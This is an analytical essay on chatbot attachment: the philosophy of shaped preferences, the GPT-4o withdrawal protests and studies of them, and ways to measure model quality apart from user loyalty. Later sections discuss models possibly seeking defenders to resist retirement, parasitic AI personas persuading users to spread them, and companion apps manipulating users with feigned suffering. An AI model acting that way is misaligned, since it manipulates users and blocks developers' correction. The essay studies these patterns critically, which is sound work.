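Elster didn't think all adjustment to circumstances was bad. He contrasted the fox with people who know what is out of reach and deliberately cultivate wants they can satisfy, which he called character planning. The lonely man could do this too, by accepting that he will spend most evenings alone and deciding to make a habit of talking to a chatbot. Colburn argues that Elster never explained what separates such a person from the fox. The unconscious change in the fox's preference can't be the whole difference, because people don't consciously decide to become hungry or sleepy either, and those desires don't threaten anyone's autonomy.

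### Choices that change the chooser

If a product can change what people want, we have to decide whether to trust their judgment from before the change or after it. Policy researchers face this problem with nudges, which are measures such as reminders and default options that steer people without removing choices. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, points out that this standard is usually easy to apply. For example, if a man with heart disease wants to take his medicine but forgets, he would welcome a text reminder from his doctor beforehand and is glad when he gets it.

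The standard that a nudge should leave people better off as judged by themselves is harder to apply when the nudge changes their preferences. One of Sunstein's characters, Jonathan, likes to phone friends while driving until a set of vivid warnings persuades him to stop. He would have rejected the change in advance, but afterwards he endorses it and can't imagine why anyone would phone while driving. Another, Mary, has no prior view about health insurance and comes to prefer whichever plan is her default, whether it is a cheap one with limited cover or an expensive one with full cover. Either default makes her better off as judged by herself, so the standard can't be used to choose between them.

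Chatbot users may be in Mary's position more often than in Jonathan's. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people came to like the cold versions more over the month, so if a company made its model less warm, many users might come to like that too.

In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) extend the point to transformative experiences, arguing that the standard is indeterminate there because people might be happy with their choice either way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, such an experience teaches a person what something is like, which they couldn't have known otherwise, and changes their core preferences or goals. The entry's example is falling in love for the first time, whether with a partner, a child, a friend or a pet.

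L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) illustrates the difficulty with a one-time offer to become a vampire. Everyone you could ask, including all your friends and relatives, has already accepted. They sincerely tell you it is the best thing that ever happened to them, and they know more than you do about being a vampire, but they are all judging by vampire standards.

Most people who use a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet don't go through this kind of change, though some attachments come closer. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes a GPT-4o user who wrote that every model can say "I love you" but "only GPT‑4o made me feel it". Many people would find the idea of loving a program absurd until it happened to them, and might then find a life without it bleak.

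Sometimes a person's earlier judgement is the better guide, and sometimes their later one is. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, learns that soothing her worries about her health is easier than helping her eat well. Alice ends up eating badly but content, and she endorses what the assistant did, although she would have been horrified at the start. That case favours her earlier judgement. In another example, a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants at the start and sticks to it. If he initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he was about to start questioning them.

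Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, argues that expecting to be glad of a choice later doesn't show that it is the right one. A drug might lead someone to make disastrous choices and feel delighted with them, but knowing this in advance is no reason to take it. Even reasonable gladness can fail to justify a choice. If a fourteen-year-old has a child now, she will love the child and reasonably be glad she had it. If she waits, she will also be glad she waited. If later gladness settled the matter, she both should and shouldn't have a child now, which is impossible.

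A user's gladness about a chatbot may be entirely reasonable, but that doesn't show that the company was right to cultivate it. Ben could be glad that he found the model, but he might otherwise have joined an evening class, and he would have been glad of that too.

### Dogs and infants

People may have selected dogs for being appealing, which makes our attachment to them a close parallel to attachment to chatbots. Few people want to give up their attachment to dogs, and we should consider that before condemning attachments that something has shaped us to feel. In *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs*, Kaminski, Waller and colleagues (2019) dissected the faces of six dogs and four grey wolves. Dogs routinely had a muscle that raises the inner eyebrow, while wolves had only a few fibres or a small tendon in its place. The researchers also filmed 27 shelter dogs and nine wolves for about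 two minutes each while a stranger stood nearby. The typical dog raised its inner eyebrows ten times and the typical wolf twice.

Raising the inner eyebrow makes a dog's eyes look larger and more like an infant's, and resembles the face people make when sad. In an earlier study, shelter dogs that made this movement more often were adopted faster. Kaminski and colleagues suggest that people, perhaps without realising it, took better care of dogs that made the movement, and so bred more of them. They write that dogs "hijacked the human caregiving response". Mutual gaze also seems to raise oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, in both dog and owner, much as it does in mothers and infants.

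Later research has cast doubt on part of this account. Cunningham, Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Coyotes can do 'puppy dog eyes' too*, dissected ten coyotes and found that they also have the muscle, although coyotes were never domesticated. They argue it is more likely that the common ancestor had the muscle and grey wolves lost it. They also cite an experiment in which dogs raised their eyebrows more when a machine gave them food than when a person did. Sexton, Diogo and colleagues (2024), in *Raising an Eye at Facial Muscle Morphology in Canids*, also conclude that such muscles are not unique to dogs. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Anne Burrows, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, has acknowledged that the wolf may be the unusual species.

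So human preference may not have produced this muscle, although it could still have made dogs use it more. The ethical comparison holds either way. Even if people did breed dogs for sad eyebrows, an owner who learned this would be unlikely to decide that their friendship with their dog was a fraud.

A parent's love for an infant is an even clearer case. The infant's large eyes and forehead help cause it, as do hormones. A parent would probably have loved almost any baby they brought home from the hospital, so the love is poor evidence that this one is exceptional. It also makes parents questionable judges of whether other people should have children. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, considers the objection that parents' testimony is unreliable because they will reason from being glad that their own children exist. Yet nobody thinks the love is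 worth less because of how it arose.

### Four tests of an attachment

If attachments to dogs and infants are legitimate and attachments to slot machines are not, a good criterion should explain the difference. Four criteria are common in the literature or in public argument about AI.

| Test | A dog people bred to be appealing | A parent's love for an infant | A slot machine | A chatbot trained on approval |
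|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the person endorse the attachment on learning its cause? | Almost always | Almost always | Often not | Many would, but perhaps not those who took flattery for impartial advice |
| Could the influence work in the open? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Probably for warmth, much less for flattery |
| Did it leave the person's judgement in charge? | No | No | No | Depends on the use |
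| Does it serve the person's interests, or only the maker's? | Usually both sides' | Mainly the child's, and often the parent's | Mostly the maker's, among heavy players | Varies, and rarely measured |

Endorsement is appealing because it leaves the decision with the person concerned. Colburn's version requires only that they would judge the thing valuable if they reflected on it, whether or not they have. It also fits the cases of the dog and the slot machine. Mollie, the video poker player, understood her habit well and didn't endorse it.

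But people can be mistaken both when they endorse an attachment and when they disown one. Colburn recounts Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband, who doesn't want to wash the dishes but wishes she did. On reflection she endorses obedience, yet her reluctance seems more her own than that endorsement does. Similarly, someone who has heard chatbot users mocked might disown a habit that has been doing them good, and someone a chatbot has flattered for a year might endorse the habit for reasons the chatbot supplied.

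Colburn's answer is to ask whether the influence was covert, meaning that it could explain the person's commitment only if it stayed hidden from them. An influence isn't covert just because the person didn't notice it. He borrows two examples from the philosopher Roger Crisp. In the first, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and people come out wanting some. They think they want it because it is delicious. If they learn about the frames, they may go on wanting ice cream, but they will need some other reason. In the second, an advertisement links a brand of cosmetics to an unconscious desire for adventure. Stating the link outright, as in "Do you have a sense of adventure? Then use this brand", would make it laughable.

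The same test works well on flattery. If a chatbot told the man with the bicycle repair shop, "Your budget is sound, and I say so because people who hear this tend to come back," he would get nothing from the compliment. Warmth is different, since people can enjoy a kind voice while knowing that engineers chose it. Dogs and babies also remain appealing to people who know why they find them appealing.

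But an open influence can still be harmful. Near misses on a slot machine may work less well on players who understand them, but Mollie knew what the machine did to her and kept playing. Sensitized wanting could explain this, since it doesn't depend on what the person believes.

Bypassing someone's judgement does not seem enough to discredit the attachment that results. Gerald Dworkin, whom Colburn discusses, wanted to separate influences that subvert people's critical faculties from those that improve them, and his examples of the bad kind were hypnotic suggestion, manipulation and subliminal messages. But a newborn's big eyes bypass judgement as thoroughly as any subliminal message, and parents don't weigh the evidence for and against their baby. A test that discredited every attachment formed this way would discredit parents' love for their children.

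The infant differs from the hypnotist because a parent's love doesn't replace a judgement the parent needs to make. Parents don't use their feelings about a baby to decide whether they can afford a mortgage. But people do ask chatbots such questions, and a bond that makes them trust an answer more than it deserves interferes with their judgement just when they rely on it. The slot machine interfered with Mollie in a different way, because she had made up her own mind about gambling but couldn't act on her decision.

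The remaining test is whether the attachment serves the user's interests or only the maker's. Results are a better guide to this than motives, since a baker who cares only about money may bake excellent bread, while slot machine designers who meant no harm helped to make machines that ruined people. It also matters whether the process that produced the attachment would have changed if the results had been bad. Early dog breeding probably passes this test to some extent, because people would have driven off an appealing dog that bit them. A/B testing for retention would lead to a change only if the harm drove users away.

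Infants complicate the test because parents often give up a great deal for them. We think parental love is good partly because it meets the infant's real and pressing needs. A dog needs feeding too. Some companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested displayed messages suggesting that the AI would suffer if the user left, which is the kind of reason that makes it right to go back to a crying child. Unless the model really would suffer, a user who stays for that reason is giving up time to meet a need that doesn't exist.

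### The case for trusting users

Discounting an attachment to a chatbot because of its origin may look like telling adults that they don't know what is good for them. The strongest argument against doing so starts from Hayek's observation that almost every taste has a cause outside the person. Critics of chatbots also learned their values somewhere, including their preference for human company and their suspicion of technology companies, yet they don't regard those values as suspect. Discounting only other people's attachments on these grounds, especially those of lonely people, is a form of snobbery.

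Users also know more about their own circumstances than outsiders do. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thinks that socially ostracised or neurodivergent people may benefit from practising their social skills with a friendly chatbot or using it like a journal. Someone with plenty of friends may not see the point. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, argues that despite decades of research on human error, regulators should defer by default to people's choices about their own lives, as long as those choices are adequately informed and sufficiently free of bias.

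Discrediting preferences because of their origin also raises a political worry about who gets to overrule whom. Hayek suspected that Galbraith's argument, if valid, would license the state to make people spend their income on purposes Galbraith approved of. The economist Robert Sugden makes a related objection to nudges, arguing that if we judge people by the "latent" preferences they would supposedly have without bias or error, the policy becomes "straightforwardly paternalistic". Sunstein replies that he and Thaler never denied being paternalists. He says their paternalism concerns means and not ends, like that of a satnav, which suggests a better route to a destination the driver has chosen. Many people seem to want such help. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any problem with self-control, 70% said they did.

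The satnav comparison is reassuring only while the destination stays fixed. Sunstein quotes the end of *1984*, where Winston Smith has "won the victory over himself" and loves Big Brother. Winston would pass a test that looked only at what he thinks afterwards. Nothing so sinister happens to chatbot users, but the same logic applies. If a company's training can strengthen a user's attachment, it may also strengthen the user's belief that the attachment is a good one, especially if the user discusses the question with the chatbot. Debunking arguments then apply to that endorsement as well as to the demand it was supposed to vindicate.

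This reply is easy to overuse. It would be absurd to treat a user's objections as authentic and their approval as brainwashing. Because a company may have produced the endorsement, we need evidence that the attachment hasn't shaped, but this doesn't mean the company's critics should decide instead. For cases like Mary's, Sunstein suggests studying people's welfare directly and looking at what informed people choose when they choose actively instead of accepting a default. For chatbots, it would also help to hear from people who were once attached and no longer are, since Paul's vampire story includes no one in that position.

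### Which tests survive

Bypassing a person's judgement can't be enough to discredit an attachment, because parental love bypasses judgement too. An attachment is still open to objection if it rests on a mistake about what the chatbot is doing, or if the person wants to stop and can't. Being open with users about the training is the best way to detect such a mistake. If an explanation of the training would end the attachment, then the attachment depended on the user not knowing, and its origin does discredit it. Otherwise, its origin alone is no longer an objection.

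Users' judgments of their own attachments still count, but endorsing an attachment and disowning it carry different weight. If an informed user disowns an attachment, that is usually good reason to think it isn't worth having, unless the user is merely ashamed of it. The presumption that Sunstein describes applies when an informed user endorses one, but it no longer holds if independent evidence shows that the person is doing worse, as it would for Carla, however warmly she speaks of the model.

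That leaves the effect on the person's interests to decide most cases, and this depends far more on what happens to the person than on how the attachment began. Suppose a widower knows that engineers tuned his chatbot to be warm. He sleeps well, still sees his daughter on Sundays and looks forward to his evening conversation with the chatbot. There is no reason to think less of his attachment than of someone else's fondness for a dog. If he also believes the chatbot is an impartial judge of his investments, he is mistaken, and the company should correct that belief, which it can do without taking away the conversation he enjoys.

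## What petitions and protests can show

Most users' attachment to a chatbot stays private until the company decides to withdraw it. People who have never written a review may then sign a petition or post about their loss, and the company has to judge how much it can conclude from their protest. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained partly on users' choices between answers and withdrew from ChatGPT twice.

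### Two withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

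The restored service differed slightly from the original. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed in late September 2025 that the system could switch models when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February.

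The petitions against this had more than 20,000 signatures, but reports differ on how many petitions there were. The Wall Street Journal article in To Vima reports more than half a dozen, while GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026) describes one on Change.org with 21,900 signatures. A total across several petitions may count some people more than once.

### Why 0.1% is also a distorted signal

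OpenAI justified the final retirement partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Approval training tends to inflate demand, but OpenAI's limits on access pushed this figure down. Only people paying at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat.

The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) objects to this 0.1% statistic as "denominator inflation". It puts ChatGPT's total at about 800 million users, most of them on free accounts that couldn't use the model. On that total, 0.1% is 800,000 people a day. The model's share among users who could choose it is 0.1% divided by the fraction of users who had access. That share would be 2% if one user in twenty had access, or 5% if one in fifty did.

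Many people also stay with a product's default model, which increased GPT-4o's use while it was the default and reduced it afterwards. The switching that began in September also gave people less reason to choose GPT-4o, since they might not get its answers.

A lack of demand normally counts against a model trained to attract users, but it counts much less when the price and the menu can explain it. The 0.1% figure helps estimate how many people a retirement would affect, but not how much each of them would lose.

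### Who posted, and what they wanted

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the first protest. Two researchers read 1,482 English-language posts that carried the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment, such as mourning GPT-4o as a friend, and about 13% expressed practical dependence, such as having built a business routine around it. Roughly 6% expressed both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, which posted an average of nearly four times each.

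Lai also examined why private grievances turned into a campaign. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the rest, but these posts were not detectably more likely to express grief. The link with rights was strongest in posts with words such as "forced", where 16 out of 31 used such language. Lai calls this suggestive, because 31 posts are few and a correlation can't show that losing the choice caused the protest. The #keep4o movement is less careful. In its press release, it calls the uprising "mathematically predictable" and credits Lai with establishing a neurological form of bereavement, which nobody could do by reading posts.

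Wu collected a much larger set of 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, made by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu used the language model GPT-4o mini to sort them by the reasons people gave and the demands they made. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 40% contained a reason for keeping the model or opposing the changes to it.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
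|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The model's style and the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| The public interest and social ethics | 25% |
| Personalised help and a shared history of working together | 11% |
| Other | 2% |

Some 48% of the classifiable posts made a demand, and the most common demand was not for the model itself.

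| Demand | Share of posts that made a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and take responsibility for them | 46% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop interfering with the model's behaviour | 21% |
| Let users choose their model | 20% |
| Stop stigmatising users | 13% |
| Respect the rights and welfare of users or AI | 12% |
| Give fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |
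| Preserve the model for the long term or let people run it themselves | 4% |
| Other specific demands | 1% |
| Compensate users or provide another remedy | 1% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because one post could contain two reasons and up to three demands. They are also approximate. A human researcher and five language models agreed reasonably well on the main reasons in a sample of 200 posts, but Wu has not yet checked the sorting of demands in the same way.

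These studies show that the protesters wanted more than their companion back. They can't show what ChatGPT's users in general thought, because people chose whether to post. Neither people who moved happily to GPT-5 nor people whom GPT-4o had harmed had much reason to use the hashtag. The accounts in Wu's study posted about ten times each on average, so a few very active posters could have shaped the results. If 800,000 people a day were using GPT-4o, the 6,270 accounts would amount to less than 1% of that number.

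The results also depend on whose posts researchers collect. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours after the model was withdrawn and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts but 38% of the English ones.

The movement's press release also reports a survey of 604 users, in which 75% said that GPT-4o had increased their connections with other people and 1% reported worse social outcomes. Unlike most petitions, the survey covered the model's effects on users' lives. But it came from the community campaigning to save the model, so it probably reached few people who had given up GPT-4o because it was bad for them.

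### Had the later models lost their empathy?

Many protesters said that the newer models were cold and had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* by comparing GPT-4o with two later OpenAI models. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 conversations, ten messages each, about troubles such as bereavement, panic attacks and loneliness. Each model went through every conversation five times, and a language model scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

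| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Noticing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be chance, and they favoured the newer models. GPT-4o was the most cautious about giving advice and the worst at noticing danger, and chance would not readily explain these two differences. In one conversation, a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm. GPT-4o's average score for noticing the crisis fell to 3.6 in its second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. Users could hardly have reported this failing in a petition, because a person in crisis is badly placed to judge whether a chatbot has noticed.

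Keeman and Keeman suggest that so many people felt something was missing because GPT-4o's replies varied more, and people remembered the occasional strikingly perceptive one. This is a guess, and o4-mini is a difficult case for it because its empathy scores varied even more, yet it inspired no comparable movement. Keeman and Keeman respond that few people used o4-mini for conversation.

The experiment doesn't settle whether the protesters were wrong. All three models scored near the top of the empathy scale, which left little room to detect a difference. No human experts checked the scores, and the scoring tool belongs to the first author's company. GPT-5-mini is the smallest model of its generation, whereas OpenAI said most use had moved to GPT-5.2. The GPT-4o in the test may not have been the version people loved, because OpenAI never gave developers a permanent copy of the later version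 that ran in ChatGPT.

People may also have used "empathy" to mean something the judge didn't score, such as playfulness or ready agreement. Blind comparisons by former users would test their complaint more fairly.

### Grief after an update

The distress was real whether or not the newer models were worse. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which Julian De Freitas and his colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two major updates: the arrival of GPT-5 in August 2025 and the companion app Replika's abrupt removal of erotic role-play in February 2023. The share of negative posts rose from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forums and from 13% to 38% in the Replika ones. People wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

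Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 15% of those about ChatGPT and 20% of those about Replika also mentioned mental health, using terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These terms aren't diagnoses, and De Freitas points out that Reddit users are more likely than most to be heavy users. Comparing the same forums before and after an update is better than looking only at a protest hashtag, because it shows how much people were already complaining. But an unpopular update attracts angry people who weren't posting before.

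De Freitas says that attachment to an AI can make people feel secure and more resilient. He doesn't regard it as a problem in itself, but he worries that it leaves them exposed to whatever the company does next. Companies have done little about this risk. According to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), no platform had yet designed an ending for these relationships.

### Four claims in one petition

A petition to save a model usually combines several claims, and approval training doesn't affect them all in the same way.

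| Claim | What would support it | What approval training does to it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is good | Benefits to users, measured apart from their fondness for the model | Makes users' praise much weaker evidence |
| Losing it will hurt | Distress among people who lose it | Doesn't weaken the claim, and may make it truer |
| The replacement is worse for my work | Results from both models on the same tasks | Weakens the claim little if users can check the results, and more if the complaint is about manner |
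| The company owed me notice or a choice | Promises, payments and the cost of switching | Doesn't weaken the claim |

Contamination most weakens the claim that the model is good, because signatures measure demand, which the model's own training may have produced. The man who credits GPT-4o with talking him out of suicide offers much better evidence than a signature because he describes a particular benefit, but his is only one account.

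The claim that losing the model will hurt users is different, because their distress is the harm itself, not just evidence of it. If training doubles the number of people who would grieve for a model, it doubles the number who will be hurt when the company withdraws it, even if the model never helped them. The company then has more reason to withdraw the model carefully, although it has less reason to believe users' praise.

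How much that harm should count depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose the three invented users from the discussion of whether an attachment's origin discredits it each have three bad months after losing the chatbot, then return to the wellbeing they had before they started using it.

- Carla drops from 44 to 38 for three months and then rises to 50. She loses 18 point-months and gains six more each month after that, so six months after the withdrawal she has broken even.
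- Ben drops from 50 to 40 and then returns to 50. He loses 30 point-months and never gets them back, although the chatbot had done nothing for him.
- Ana drops from 60 to 45 and then recovers only to 50. She goes on losing ten points every month unless she finds something as good.

All three might sign the same petition. Their distress gives the company a reason to withdraw the model gently, with notice and perhaps a period in which both the old and new models are available. Only Ana's case is also a reason to keep it permanently. Treating distress as a reason to keep every model would reward companies for making their products painful to give up. A company could also let existing users keep a model while closing it to new ones, so that no one else becomes attached to it before it is withdrawn.

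Evidence can often settle whether the replacement is worse for someone's work. One user Lai quotes called GPT-4o a partner in a creative business and its sudden removal a "huge blow". Lost working time is easy to establish, and it counts even if the new model is better on average, because the user had spent months learning to get good results from the old one. If the user complains that the new model is less creative, the old model may have shaped the taste behind that judgment, so testing the complaint would require comparing the work itself.

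Whether users were owed notice or a choice depends on what the company promised and what they had paid for. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice of the final retirement. The movement says that Altman had promised "plenty" of notice and later said there were no plans to retire the model. The Journal's account of the October livestream is more qualified, saying Altman promised that paying adults would keep access, at least for now. Anyone can check such statements against a recording, and the result doesn't depend on how the training affected users' feelings.

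Wu's data suggest that protesters often separated the demand for fair notice and an adequate replacement from appeals to trust or a relationship with the model. Among posts that made this demand, 44% appealed to users' rights and only 7% to trust or a relationship. Among posts that demanded access to GPT-4o, about 25% appealed to each.

### Attachment as an obstacle to correction

Critics of GPT-4o fear that users' loyalty can stop a developer from fixing a model. Suppose a model has a fault that people enjoy, such as excessive agreement. Training on users' approval strengthens the fault, and the people who enjoy it become attached to the model. When the developer tries to remove the model, these users protest, and the developer keeps a faulty model because people like the fault.

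GPT-4o fits this description in part. OpenAI publicly cited low use and better replacements as its reasons for retiring the model, but the Journal reports that officials said in internal meetings that they had also found its potential for harm difficult to contain. The protest of August 2025 kept it in service for six more months. In November 2025, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that it was "an insufficiently aligned model", meaning that it did not reliably behave as it should, and that he hoped it would die soon. He later deleted the post, according to The Decoder.

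Some of the evidence against GPT-4o is weaker than it looks. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, told the Journal that most of the 300 cases of delusion it had compiled involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default model in the most widely known chatbot for well over a year, so it would probably account for many of the cases even if it were no more harmful than other models.

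Naito argues that attachment shortens the period in which a company or regulator can still change a model without a backlash. He recommends measuring attachment early, replacing models in stages and letting the old and new ones overlap. The 150 posts in his study show that people reacted strongly, but not that the period ever ends. OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o, so the attachment delayed the decision but didn't prevent it. The retirement didn't end the attachment either, since Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that some users were already building their own substitutes.

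In *AI craziness* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI should either let people opt in to GPT-4o and be open about any safeguards, or announce an end date with fair warning and then remove it. He objected more to the company's half-measures than to either of these options.

### Seeking defenders and selecting for them

Saying that a model protects itself through its users can imply that it intends to. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes the cases that come closest to such intent. After reviewing hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts, Lopez concluded that certain AI "personas", characters that chatbots adopt in long conversations, were convincing users to promote the personas' interests. Users posted texts that could produce a similar persona in other people's chats. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, some tried to move a persona from GPT-4o to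 Claude. Lopez thinks that most of the cases were parasitic, but that many did the user no net harm and that psychosis was the exception. Lopez looked specifically for unusual accounts, so we can't infer from the post how common they are.

A parasite can spread without intending to. A flu virus makes people cough because coughing spreads it, and the strains that spread well are the ones that survive. Models could acquire defenders in a similar way. Suppose a company tries to retire 100 models, ten of which have devoted users. Protests save eight of those ten and none of the others. All the surviving models then have devoted users, although none of them did anything to survive. Approval training strengthens this effect by favouring whatever manner brings people back. The essay *Persona Parasitology* notes that discussion of the personas has mostly been descriptive, and asks what the comparison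 with parasites would predict.

The two explanations predict different behaviour. If a model seeks defenders, its appeals for help should be more frequent when it is told that the company plans to retire it, and less frequent when it is told that protest is useless. If training has merely selected for a lovable manner, the model should be equally charming either way. Researchers could vary this information at random in test conversations and count the appeals. Even a clear difference would need careful interpretation, since a model that has learned from science fiction may produce a plea for its life simply because one fits the scene.

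The GPT-4o protesters objected to losing a product they liked, and they would have done so even if the model had never mentioned its own future. Their movement alleges that OpenAI instructed GPT-4o to present the switch to a newer model as positive, safe and beneficial. If that is true, the company used people's trust in the model to win their consent to its removal, so their consent is also a distorted measure of what they want.

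The distinction affects what a developer should do. If the cause is selection, the developer can change what it rewards and which models it keeps. If a model were pursuing its own survival, it might find ways around those changes, which would be a much more serious safety problem.

### The charge of stigma

The #keep4o movement replies that this line of argument insults users. In its press release, the movement says that neurodivergent people used GPT-4o as a "cognitive bridge" to a world they find hard to navigate, and that calling this addiction or delusion is inaccurate. It also accuses OpenAI of marketing the model as a companion and then treating companionship as an illness. It complains of mockery too, citing an OpenAI employee who advertised a "4o Funeral Celebration" on a San Francisco beach for the day the model was retired.

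The reply rightly objects to the common practice of treating every defence of a model as proof that the model has captured its defender. By that standard, no user could ever give evidence in the model's favour. If someone says that GPT-4o helped them finish a doctorate, a critic should check that claim before speculating about the person's state of mind. The argument from selection would apply just as well if every signatory were healthy and sensible and had liked the model for ordinary reasons.

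But the movement also says that OpenAI "spent millions teaching us to trust this model". That is a good reason to hold OpenAI responsible for what happened to people when it took the model away. If the movement makes this argument, though, it also has to accept that the petition is weaker evidence of how good the model was, because by its own account OpenAI set out to produce the trust that the petition expresses.

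### Standard Voice and Claude Opus 3

On 10 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire ChatGPT's Standard and Advanced voices on 11 December and keep only the newer Live voice. It had tried to remove Standard Voice in 2025 but kept it after complaints. The new protest is smaller than the one over GPT-4o, with thousands of signatures across a handful of petitions, according to SEXTECHGUIDE's *ChatGPT users petition OpenAI to spare 'Standard' voice for a second time* (2026). OpenAI again points to usage, saying that nearly everyone who uses voice in ChatGPT now uses Live, as McNeal (2026) reports in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*.

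Much of this dispute is about differences anyone can check. Standard Voice turns speech into text, has a language model write a reply, and then reads the reply aloud. This makes it slow. Live can listen and speak at once, but users complain that it can't read their earlier messages and that its answers are shallower. Approval training has less to do with such complaints than with a preference for a flattering personality.

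The organiser of *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* has also learned from the GPT-4o campaign. The organiser asks supporters to write about work, accessibility and subscriptions, and not to focus on ChatGPT as a romantic partner or only companion, or on being unable to cope without a voice, because OpenAI might treat their complaints as unhealthy reliance. This is ordinary campaigning, and the practical reasons may all be true, but a researcher who sorted the resulting comments as Wu sorted the #keep4o posts would underestimate supporters' attachment.

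One petitioner, Luna, wrote that the Standard version of a voice called Cove sounds like his late brother, and that losing it would be like "losing him again". His attachment comes from a chance resemblance, so OpenAI's training can't have produced it. His grief isn't evidence that Standard Voice is better than Live, but it is a good reason to let him keep the voice if the cost is small.

Anthropic took roughly that approach with Claude Opus 3, an older model with a devoted following. It retired the model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers of its chatbot, and to developers on request. It had already promised to preserve the underlying files of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Preservation matters because a company can't easily recreate a deleted model. According to The Decoder, Roon has explained that a model's personality can shift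 with every training run, even with the same data.

Keeping an old model available spares its users the loss and gives them a choice, and the company doesn't have to decide whether they are right about the model's merits. It costs money, though, and it suits a model that the developer considers safe enough to leave running. OpenAI's officials did not see GPT-4o that way. Anthropic also interviewed Opus 3 about its retirement and gave it a blog because it expressed a wish to keep writing. Since training shapes what a model says it wants, the interview is weak evidence of what would be good for the model.

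## Measuring value apart from attachment

A company must judge how good its models are when it chooses which of several candidates to release, though it can keep an old model available without doing so. If training has contaminated its demand signals, it needs evidence less affected by attachment. Several methods can provide such evidence, some of them developed for social media, cigarettes and gambling. Each removes some kinds of contamination but not others.

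### Blind comparison

In a blind comparison, people choose between two answers without knowing which model wrote which. This removes the influence of the name, including loyalty to a favourite model and resentment at its replacement.

VentureBeat describes a test of this kind that an anonymous developer put online in August 2025, soon after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Visitors chose between the two models' answers to the same prompt for 5, 10 or 20 rounds, then learned which model they had chosen more often. The developer used a version of GPT-5 that doesn't reason before answering, and told both models to answer briefly and without formatting, because formatting would have made them too easy to tell apart.

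A slight majority of the people who posted their results on social media had preferred GPT-5. This is weak evidence, because people chose whether to post and surprising results are more fun to share. Many individual results may also have been luck. Someone who picks at random for five rounds will still appear to favour one model. Over 20 rounds, one model would have to win at least 15 for chance to be an unlikely explanation, since random choices produce a split that uneven only about 4% of the time.

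In the blind test, people who used ChatGPT for emotional support, creative work or casual conversation often still chose GPT-4o. If that pattern is real, the name alone doesn't explain their loyalty. But a blind test still reflects people's tastes, including any they acquired from the model. Someone used to GPT-4o's enthusiasm can prefer it without seeing a label, and may even recognise it. The test also left out things users could reasonably value, such as the model's memory of earlier conversations and how it behaves over a long conversation.

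### Correcting for style

Voters on the public leaderboard LMArena, now called Arena, don't know which models they are comparing either, but they can still reward presentation over content. The leaderboard fits the Bradley–Terry model to their votes, with a strength β for each chatbot in place of a score for each answer. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four terms to the difference between two chatbots' strengths:

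P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

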